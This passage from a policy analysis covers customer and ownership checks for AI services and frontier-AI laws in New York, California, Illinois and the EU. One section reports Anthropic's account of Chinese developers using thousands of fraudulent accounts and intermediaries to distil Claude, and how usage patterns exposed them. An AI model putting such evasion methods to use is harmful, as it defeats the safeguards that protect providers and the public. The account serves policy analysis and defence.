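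Anthropic did not explain how it counts indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60% of a German customer. If Anthropic checks each link in the chain separately, as BIS does, the German company has a Chinese majority owner and can't use Claude. If it multiplies the stakes, the Chinese interest is 36%, and the customer passes the numerical test.

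Finding out who owns an organisation is harder. Anthropic asks only some customers to verify themselves. When it asks an organisation, it collects a legal name, an address and a business registration number, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The person applying also shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the check. Anthropic's list of what to prepare doesn't include a share register or a declaration of beneficial owners.

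A registration number can be used to find a company's owners in countries with open company registers, such as the United Kingdom, but not in Delaware, which keeps no public list of shareholders. Anthropic may buy ownership data from specialist firms, as BIS advises exporters to do. Even so, Megaspeed would probably have passed these checks in 2024 because it had a real registration number, a Singapore address and a Singaporean owner.

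Anthropic's contract gives it more power over customers than its checks do. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Anthropic can also suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its policy on acceptable uses or its separate policy on supported countries, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Because the duty to provide information refers to the acceptable-use policy, a customer might argue that it doesn't have to produce its share register, but this would do little to protect it from suspension. A customer who disputes a decision must try to settle the matter informally for 45 days before going to private arbitration, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else.

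The ban works well against companies that have a well-known parent company or answer questions honestly. In July 2026, unnamed sources claimed that Chinese companies including Ant Financial were still using Claude, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

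### The fraudulent accounts of early 2026

Anthropic had already described a much larger failure of its customer checks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The developers reached Claude partly through intermediaries.

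| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests, which it traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to the requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

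MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

None of this evidence came from asking customers who they were. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because large numbers of accounts were making very similar requests about a few valuable skills. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily make, and many of the individual requests looked harmless. Anthropic used internet addresses and other technical data to work out who was behind the campaigns, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems.

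Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions, but it hasn't published the underlying data, so outsiders can't check them. Its evidence that particular employees were involved also doesn't quite show that their employers ordered the work, though 13 million exchanges would be unusual for a private project. Anthropic competes with all three developers, and it used the report to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly or answered requests for comment when it published its article.

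In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also built new detection tools and began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. These steps may help Anthropic catch the next campaign sooner, but it can't recover the answers the three developers already have.

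DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are all based in China, so the older location-based ban would have excluded them if they had given their real names, and the new ownership test made no difference to them. Whenever they were stopped, it was because Anthropic could recognise a pattern of use and close the accounts. It could have done that before it knew which company was responsible.

### Who can use the most capable cyber models

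Developers check customers much more carefully before giving them models that are good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic started by choosing the customers itself. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, across more than 15 countries. Anthropic wanted organisations whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that a serious attack on the code of most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements first.

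Most security teams don't look after software for 100 million people, so Anthropic also takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October 2026 to cover its Mythos models, has three levels:

- Defense Access, for defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access, for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Each can have up to 75 approved users.
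- Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids and flight software, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Each level requires stricter proof. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a photo ID and a description of the work. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access also needs publicly verifiable evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. These documents are good evidence that a firm does security work but weak evidence of who owns it, and none of the three levels requires shareholder records.

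OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which gives approved users fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. It gained two tiers in August 2026, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Ordinary customers can use Astra with its standard safeguards, but an organisation generally needs Red approval to get fewer refusals from it. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

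Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check for organisations, run by Persona, which Anthropic also uses, followed by a separate review by OpenAI. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

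| Programme | Who chooses the users | Main proof | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Importance of the organisation's software; security requirements | No appeal announced |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government at the top level | Identity, and evidence of security work that rises with the level | A new application after seven days |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Business verification, then OpenAI's own review | Another attempt at verification if OpenAI offers one |

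Applicants have little protection against a mistake. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had called him ineligible after Persona had confirmed his identity. Anthropic had approved him at once. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but OpenAI has since admitted that a technical fault in its verification process affected some Blue users, who lost access and had to reapply.

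Anthropic has an appeal form for people who think it wrongly banned their accounts, and its own staff review the appeals. Neither company offers an independent appeal for a refused application. The lack of one matters more as the models improve, because a testing firm that can't use them may lose work to one that can. A public licensing authority would normally have to give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court.

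### Customer checks as public law

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a legal requirement for companies that rent out AI chips to check who their customers are, modeled on the rules for banks. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust as technology changed, so most cloud customers would never notice them. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

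Egan and Heim saw this as an improvement on controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can limit or cut off a customer at any time. But cloud companies, which included Megaspeed, will only do this if they want to or fear what will happen if they don't.

Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 by treating cloud companies as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. A cloud company would keep records of who rented large amounts of compute and how much they used. It would verify customers' claims, for example that a training run had stayed below a legal limit. It would also enforce the rules by refusing or suspending customers who broke them. These roles need different powers. A regulator can get records with a simple reporting duty, but a company that shuts down a customer's training run at a regulator's request needs legal protection in case the regulator was wrong.

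The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to run a customer identification programme, verify their foreign customers, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. If a customer was a company, providers would have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. Commerce could have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

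The proposed definition of an owner is better than Anthropic's for finding a hidden controller. Suppose Megaspeed had applied to rent chips from an American cloud company in early 2024. If Alice Huang was running Megaspeed, it would have had to name her as someone with substantial control, even though she owned no shares on paper. It might have lied, but that would have given investigators a false statement to an American company.

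The proposal doesn't bind anyone. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and does not appear to have done so since. That order was the basis for the proposed reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke, so Commerce could probably still finish that part. For now, the closest requirement in force is BIS's remote-access rule, which makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centres about their customer checks.

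### What a cloud company can see without reading customer data

A cloud provider knows the name on the account, who signed the contract and the internet addresses from which people log in. If a customer claims to be in Singapore but its administrators always log in from somewhere else, the provider has a reason to ask questions.

Payment records can reveal more than a share register. If an outside company pays for a tenant's chips, that company may be the real customer, whoever owns the tenant. Payment records could help confirm or disprove Culper Research's claim that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed. They also helped Anthropic connect the DeepSeek accounts, some of which shared payment methods.

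Chip-hours show roughly how large a training run could be. If the hypothetical developer that rents 20,000 chips for ninety days used H100s, its bill would show 43.2 million chip-hours (20,000 × 90 × 24). An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the run could not exceed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in that format. Chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of peak speed the total would be about 6 × 10^25.

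The developer would clearly be above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider would find it harder to tell whether the developer had also passed the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the developer would fall short of 10^26 with 16-bit arithmetic but pass it with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The bill would be the same in both cases, so the provider would need technical data from the chips or an honest answer from the developer to know which was used.

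The provider can often tell what type of work the chips are doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data. Chips that answer users' requests usually work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model produces huge numbers of answers as part of its training. A provider also sees less if it supplies only the building and the machines, and the customer runs its own monitoring software.

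A company that sells access to a model can examine how customers use it, because every request passes through its systems. Anthropic could recognise distillation from the requests sent by the accounts involved. To a cloud company looking only at chip-hours, the same activity would have looked like Claude serving more customers.

### Objections to customer checks

Identity checks create collections of passports and selfies that criminals would like to steal. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or use them for training. This reduces the number of copies, but one company then holds identity documents for customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

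Monitoring raises a bigger privacy problem than identity checks do. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. For a security firm, this data could include descriptions of security flaws that its clients haven't fixed. Anthropic grants some exemptions and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control. Checks on cloud customers can avoid most of this problem, since names, payments and chip-hours don't reveal what is in a customer's files. But these records still expose business plans, because a competitor who saw a sudden rise in chip-hours could guess that a new model was coming.

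Egan and Heim's threshold convincingly addresses the concern about the cost of identity checks. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the ninety-day run would cost about $86 million, and a customer who spends that much can afford a thorough background check. The 2024 proposal was harder to defend because its identity checks would have applied to foreign customers of any size, including someone renting a small server for a website. Checks on users of cyber models also burden small firms, which have to collect certificates and references. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

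A customer who fails one company's check can go to another. An Anthropic executive expected the ownership ban to send some business to competitors, according to The Decoder. For most kinds of work, a banned company can switch to a Chinese model, so the ban probably hurts Anthropic more than the customer. It may still be worthwhile for the few models that have no close substitute.

Displacement is less of a problem for large training runs, because only a limited number of companies can supply 20,000 advanced chips at once. A law could also require all the American ones to check their customers, so none would lose business to a domestic competitor for doing so. If a developer split its work among several providers, a government that received reports from all of them could add up the parts, as long as the developer used the same name with each.

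Customer checks create a conflict of interest because a company has to look for reasons to turn away paying customers. A cloud company that suspects a large customer of hiding who owns it might prefer not to investigate. Supporters of the checks point to banks, which face the same temptation but check their customers because regulators inspect their records and fine them heavily. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since some banks have paid large fines and later broken the rules again.

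Cloud companies have a second conflict of interest, because they compete with some of the customers they would be checking. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own models, and a duty to examine its customers' training runs would give it an excuse to study a competitor. The law could limit this by specifying what a provider may collect, requiring it to separate the staff who do the checks from those who build models, and allowing it to send the reports only to the government.

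Anthropic's rules serve both security and its commercial interests. Its terms forbid all customers, whatever their country, to train competing models, so the same detection system protects the United States from Chinese distillation and Anthropic from ordinary competition. The ownership ban is better evidence of a security motive, since Anthropic gave up paying customers to impose it. But a customer who believes Anthropic has confused security with its commercial interests can complain only to Anthropic or a private arbitrator.

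## California, New York and Illinois: laws on large frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the biggest AI developers to tell the state who owns them. California's SB 53, which covers the same companies and has been in force since January 2026, doesn't require this. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.

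Under all three laws, a company takes on duties by training a very large model, and nobody has to work out first who controls it. New York then requires the company to list its owners, but that list becomes much shorter once a developer sells shares to the public. Of the five American developers in Epoch AI's data, only OpenAI is still neither publicly traded nor owned by a publicly traded company.

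### Training compute and group revenue

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. California's definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, use almost the same wording. Illinois's law matches them, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

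The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold. Because computing power the developer intends to use also counts, the duties can begin before the run passes the threshold.

The second test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

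The best-known developers exceed the revenue threshold even when their affiliates' revenue is excluded. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A regulator can apply the threshold to a company like that without deciding any question of control.

The compute test is harder for outsiders to check. Even a cloud company's bill may not show whether a training run has passed 10^26 operations. New York's Act does not require cloud companies to report large runs, so the state depends on developers to calculate their own compute use and report that they have passed the threshold.

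### Who has to prove control

Affiliates matter when a developer has little revenue of its own. Both California and New York define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", including through intermediate companies. Neither state's definitions explain what control is, and neither law has anything like the 25% test in US banking law or its scale of presumptions for smaller stakes.

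Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue trains a frontier model. A manufacturer with $3 billion in revenue owns 20% of the laboratory and can veto its budget. If the stake and veto amount to control, the laboratory is a large frontier developer rather than just a frontier developer.

The laboratory's own lawyers will be the first to decide whether it counts as a large frontier developer, and the laboratory would prefer that it didn't. The National Law Review advises developers to record their affiliates' revenue in a memorandum on whether the law covers them. If the state disagreed, its attorney general would have to sue and would normally have to prove the breach. That would require the shareholder agreement, the budget approvals and probably some emails, all of which the companies hold.

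In New York, the Act's million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the penalty section provides no fine if it fails to do so, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue. The attorney general might find another law to use. Otherwise, the state can't easily enforce this duty, and it would have to prove control over the smaller developer to impose the Act's penalties.

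### New York's list of owners

The ownership rule is in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, set out in full in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of supervision. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and three contacts.

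A private company must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own 50% or more at the time it registers.

Take an invented developer with four large shareholders. Employees and small investors hold the other 33%.

| Holder | Stake | On the list before a stock listing? | On the list afterwards? |
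|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's family company | 27% | Yes | No |
| Foreign investment fund | 26% | Yes | No |
| Cloud supplier | 10% | Yes | No |
| Chip designer | 4% | No | No |

Before the developer lists its shares, New York gets three names. Afterwards it gets none, even if every stake stays exactly the same.

The family company and the fund together hold 53%, enough to win an ordinary vote if their shares carry equal votes and they have agreed to vote together. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the two are a single owner and belong on the list, but it would first have to learn about their agreement. The chip designer is on neither list, although its contract might let it block a release.

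The rule's five-year look-back is especially useful because it covers former owners. Megaspeed was not a frontier developer, but one with the same history would have had to name its current owner, the British Virgin Islands company that owned it until November 2023, and the beneficial owners behind each. That would have given investigators an immediate reason to ask about Alice Huang. Listed companies don't have to report former owners.

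The Act leaves "beneficially own" and "interest" undefined, which matters for companies that separate voting power from equity. Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes on general matters through a single share. They belong on Anthropic's list if an interest can consist of votes, but the list may well be empty if an interest means a share of the equity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, might not appear under either reading.

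The lighter rule for listed companies is reasonable because federal securities rules generally require anyone who holds more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding. New York could therefore find the first three holders in the table by searching federal filings. This defence is weaker for shares without ordinary votes, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus named both companies, but a later investor with such shares could be harder to trace.

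New York could fix much of this without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain whatever information the supervising office asks for, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the office's rulemaking power as broad. The office could ask about voting agreements, suppliers' vetoes and who can order a halt to a training run, which would be more useful than a list of shareholders.

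### Which developers have listed their shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its own IPO in June. SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have been public for years.

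OpenAI is therefore the only one of the five developers that clearly has to use the 5% list, which would include its foundation, Microsoft and probably Amazon.

New York opened registration nine days before Anthropic's listing. If Anthropic had filed then, it would have had to name Amazon and Google. It would probably have had to file again after the listing, since a developer must renew its statement after any material change, and the second statement could have omitted both companies. By waiting until the listing to file, Anthropic could avoid naming them at all.

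The rule is unclear for private developers inside listed groups. If a listed company owns 55% of a private developer and an outside investor owns 20%, the sentence on private companies requires both names, but the sentence on listed parents requires only the listed company's. The office could reasonably require both. The ambiguity doesn't affect Google DeepMind, because its parent owns all of it.

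### The price of not filing

A developer that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of the $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic earned $365,000 about every three minutes in the third quarter. A developer that fails to correct false information faces the same daily penalty, so hiding an owner costs no more than refusing to file.

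The developer still owes its share of the state's costs. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the Act. If five developers split that equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, nearly six times the fine for a year without a filing.

The attorney general can seek larger penalties for other breaches, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply if a large developer doesn't publish or send a required document, misleads the public about its handling of catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Morrison Foerster notes that the original version of the Act allowed $10 million and $30 million.

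A missing ownership statement may also count as one of these breaches, because the developer has to send the statement to the state and the daily fine applies "in addition to any other penalty". But the National Law Review treats the two sets of penalties as distinct, and a court might decide that the legislature meant only the small daily fine to apply to this failure. Even if both applied, a first year without a filing would cost about $1.4 million.

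No company of this size would change its plans over such a fine. Laws outside the Act pose a stronger threat. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business that persistently breaks the law, and section 1428 makes it unlawful to operate in the state without a statement. Losing New York's customers would hurt OpenAI far more than the fine. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office is also a crime in New York. Nobody has tried either approach against an AI developer, but they are probably the main reason a developer would obey the ownership rule.

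### Registration so far

New York's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it by 1 January, according to The Paypers. A spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against a company that didn't register.

The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but there is no public record yet of who has registered. It may also have to release the ownership statements to anyone who asks, because the Act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's freedom-of-information law but doesn't mention ownership. The state could still withhold trade secrets.

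The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with ownership questions. The office is very new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee in September. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

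That may be enough staff to supervise a few well-known companies. But the state would have to learn that an obscure developer existed before it could find that the developer hadn't registered.

### What California and Illinois require instead

California requires the same kind of safety framework and the same reports on new models as New York. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with no increase for later violations.

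California also protects employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, while New York's RAISE Act does not. An employee may be the only person who knows that an outsider is giving the orders and is willing to talk about it. California might therefore discover a hidden controller that New York's 5% list had missed, but this depends on luck and on the controller being connected to a safety problem.

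The two laws also differ in where they apply. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such express limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California. The difference could matter for a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in its offices there, but it hardly matters for a chatbot available nationwide.

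Illinois adds independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety obligations. This addresses a weakness in the other two laws, under which the state gets most of its information from documents the developer wrote. An auditor can check the records of a model's tests against the developer's promise to run them.

An auditor doesn't need to know who owns the developer to do this, but might still learn something about who controls it. If the company that published the framework can't produce its training records because another company keeps them, the auditor will want to know why. How much the audits achieve will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Accounting firms have often been reluctant to upset the clients who hire them, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI auditors to behave differently.

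### When one company trains and another sells

A group could put training and sales in different companies. For example, TrainCo could build the model and have no revenue, while SalesCo sells access to it and takes in $2 billion a year.

If the same parent controls TrainCo and SalesCo, the affiliate test works well. SalesCo's revenue counts toward TrainCo's total, so TrainCo is a large frontier developer in California and New York. SalesCo isn't a frontier developer because it hasn't trained any models.

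The report on a new model is due when a frontier developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. TrainCo could claim that it has deployed nothing because its sister company, SalesCo, is not a third party, and SalesCo could claim that the duty belongs to TrainCo. A judge would probably reject both arguments, since the public gets the model either way. Even if they succeeded, TrainCo would still need a published safety framework.

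The problem is more serious if TrainCo and SalesCo have different owners. Suppose SalesCo pays TrainCo $60 million a year for an exclusive licence and owns no shares in it. Unless the contract gives SalesCo control, TrainCo falls below the revenue threshold. TrainCo then still has duties but is too small for New York's million-dollar penalties, while SalesCo, which has the money, has no duties.

If SalesCo commissioned the training run, a regulator could still argue that it "initiated the training" and so became a frontier developer itself, though the state would also have to show that the compute was SalesCo's to use. In New York, the two companies might count as one person because they acted in concert, but California's list of definitions has no equivalent. The New York argument would also help if one company did the first 8 × 10^25 operations and another did the remaining 3 × 10^25.

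New York's daily fine may apply to more parties than the duty to file does. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement on file, and the Act never defines "large frontier model". SalesCo could be fined for lacking a statement that only TrainCo had to file, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

Illinois would face the same arguments as California if its definitions match California's as closely as Maldonado suggests. Illinois's auditors might at least see the contract between the two companies, whereas the attorney general in California or New York would have to suspect something before seeing it.

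### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies directly instead of using a compute test. They compare this to how the United States supervises banks and insurers, whose products change too quickly for rules about each one. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

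The first of their two main arguments is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it had more time to think about each question, which it does after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

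Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce artificial training data, or the compute used in a run that failed and had to restart. California, New York and Illinois could answer differently even with identical wording, so the same model might be a frontier model in only one of them.

Their second argument is that many dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal its research methods, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous project. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a threshold. A rule about the company could cover these dangers, which a rule about models would miss.

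The state laws are already partly entity-based. They define frontier developers by compute, but they require a developer's safety framework to cover its internal governance, the security of its unreleased weights and its own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

The three states use revenue to decide which frontier developers count as large, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending to decide which companies to cover. Obvious frontier companies such as OpenAI meet either test, but the choice matters for a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. If a laboratory with no revenue and no affiliates spends $2 billion on a frontier model in 2027, their sample law would cover it at once, but it wouldn't be a large frontier developer in any of the three states. If it then earned $3 billion in 2028, it would become one only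 in 2029. New York's original Act would have covered the laboratory sooner, because it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains.

### Objections to entity-based regulation

A developer could try to evade these laws by dividing its spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Judges can hold owners responsible for a sham company, bankruptcy courts can treat related companies as one, and bank regulators have tests of common control. They add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt to evade the law would be easy to spot.

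This argument is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but much less so for a developer that has been hiding from the start, because the regulator would not know which firms are at the frontier. The legal tools listed also work better when backed by detailed rules, such as the presumptions in banking law. The state AI laws lack such rules, so an attorney general would have to argue the point from scratch.

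Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about another objection, that dangerous abilities could spread to developers far behind the frontier. A small company that could help someone build a biological weapon would spend too little to be covered. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose distinct risks and need their own rules, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting society against misuse. But they admit they don't have a very good answer for the remaining developers.

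Maldonado would keep a definition based on models but tie it to their capabilities. The first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes with the technology.

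The projected increase is less of a concern for the strictest duties, because a few large companies could train most of those 200 models. A capability test also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, because finding one would bring them under the law. A company's spending is a crude measure, but using it doesn't discourage safety testing.

### What Washington could change

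The Trump administration wants one national law to replace separate state laws, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes New York's Act as in tension with that effort. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the administration's executive order doesn't override state law, and that a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. So developers will probably still have to file in New York in January.

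Congress could override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same definition of a frontier model as California, according to Maldonado. If Congress adopted that definition, most developers would stay in the same category. If it also barred states from adding their own requirements and left out New York's disclosure statement, the ownership list would no longer be required.

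Under New York's Act, DIGIT can accept a developer's federal incident reports in place of state ones if a federal law sets a standard at least substantially equivalent to New York's. The developer then sends New York copies of the federal reports. The Act has no similar arrangement for the ownership statement.

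## The EU AI Act: duties placed on the provider

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, roughly the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply whoever owns that company and wherever it trained the model. California, New York and Illinois base their duties on the training run instead, and New York also asks for owners' names.

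The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal questions to providers within a month. There is no public record of it fining a provider, recalling a model or disputing who a model's provider is.

### How the Act defines a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take their definition of a provider from Article 3 of the Act. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model.

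Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time. Offering it as a download, through an app or over the internet counts. Internal use counts too if it is essential to a service the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris could therefore be that model's provider.

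The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Act still applies to model providers wherever they are established, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article on fines has not changed since adoption, according to the reference page *Article 101*. Published summaries of the amendments mention no change to the definition of a provider.

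The Commission's guidelines are not law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so most providers will treat them as the rules.

### The 10^25 threshold and the duty to notify

The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

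The Act presumes that a model above its 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The hypothetical developer that rents 20,000 H100s for ninety days would pass the threshold after about 15 days if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. It would know this from its plans, so the Commission expects it to estimate its training compute before the main run begins and notify on that basis. Ansari writes that compute thresholds impose duties when training is complete, but the duty to notify under this threshold arises earlier.

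The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer could honestly calculate 8 × 10^24 operations, send no notification, and turn out to have used 1.04 × 10^25. The developer is supposed to keep monitoring its use of compute and notify once it knows it has passed the threshold.

The Commission has also answered, for the EU Act, some of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about which compute counts under the American laws. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments in producing such data don't count. The compute used to train a larger model doesn't count toward a smaller model distilled from it, so distillation remains a way to stay below the threshold.

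Ansari describes another gap, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations might match the abilities of one trained with 10^26 if it does more computation each time somebody uses it. The Commission can address both gaps by designating a model as a systemic risk regardless of its training compute, but it first has to learn about the model's abilities.

A provider can argue that its model is above the threshold but poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence and can't rely on the safeguards it has added. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

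### Which company is the provider when several are involved

The Commission's guidelines cover most of the ways companies might share the work on a model.

| Situation | Provider |
|---|---|
| B develops a model for A, and A puts it on the EU market | A |
| A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C runs | A |
| Several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which releases it | Usually the coordinator, but possibly the consortium |
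| B modifies A's model using more than a third of its original training compute | B, for the modified model |
| A supplies a model outside the EU, and B builds it into a product for the EU | A, unless A has clearly excluded the EU, in which case B |

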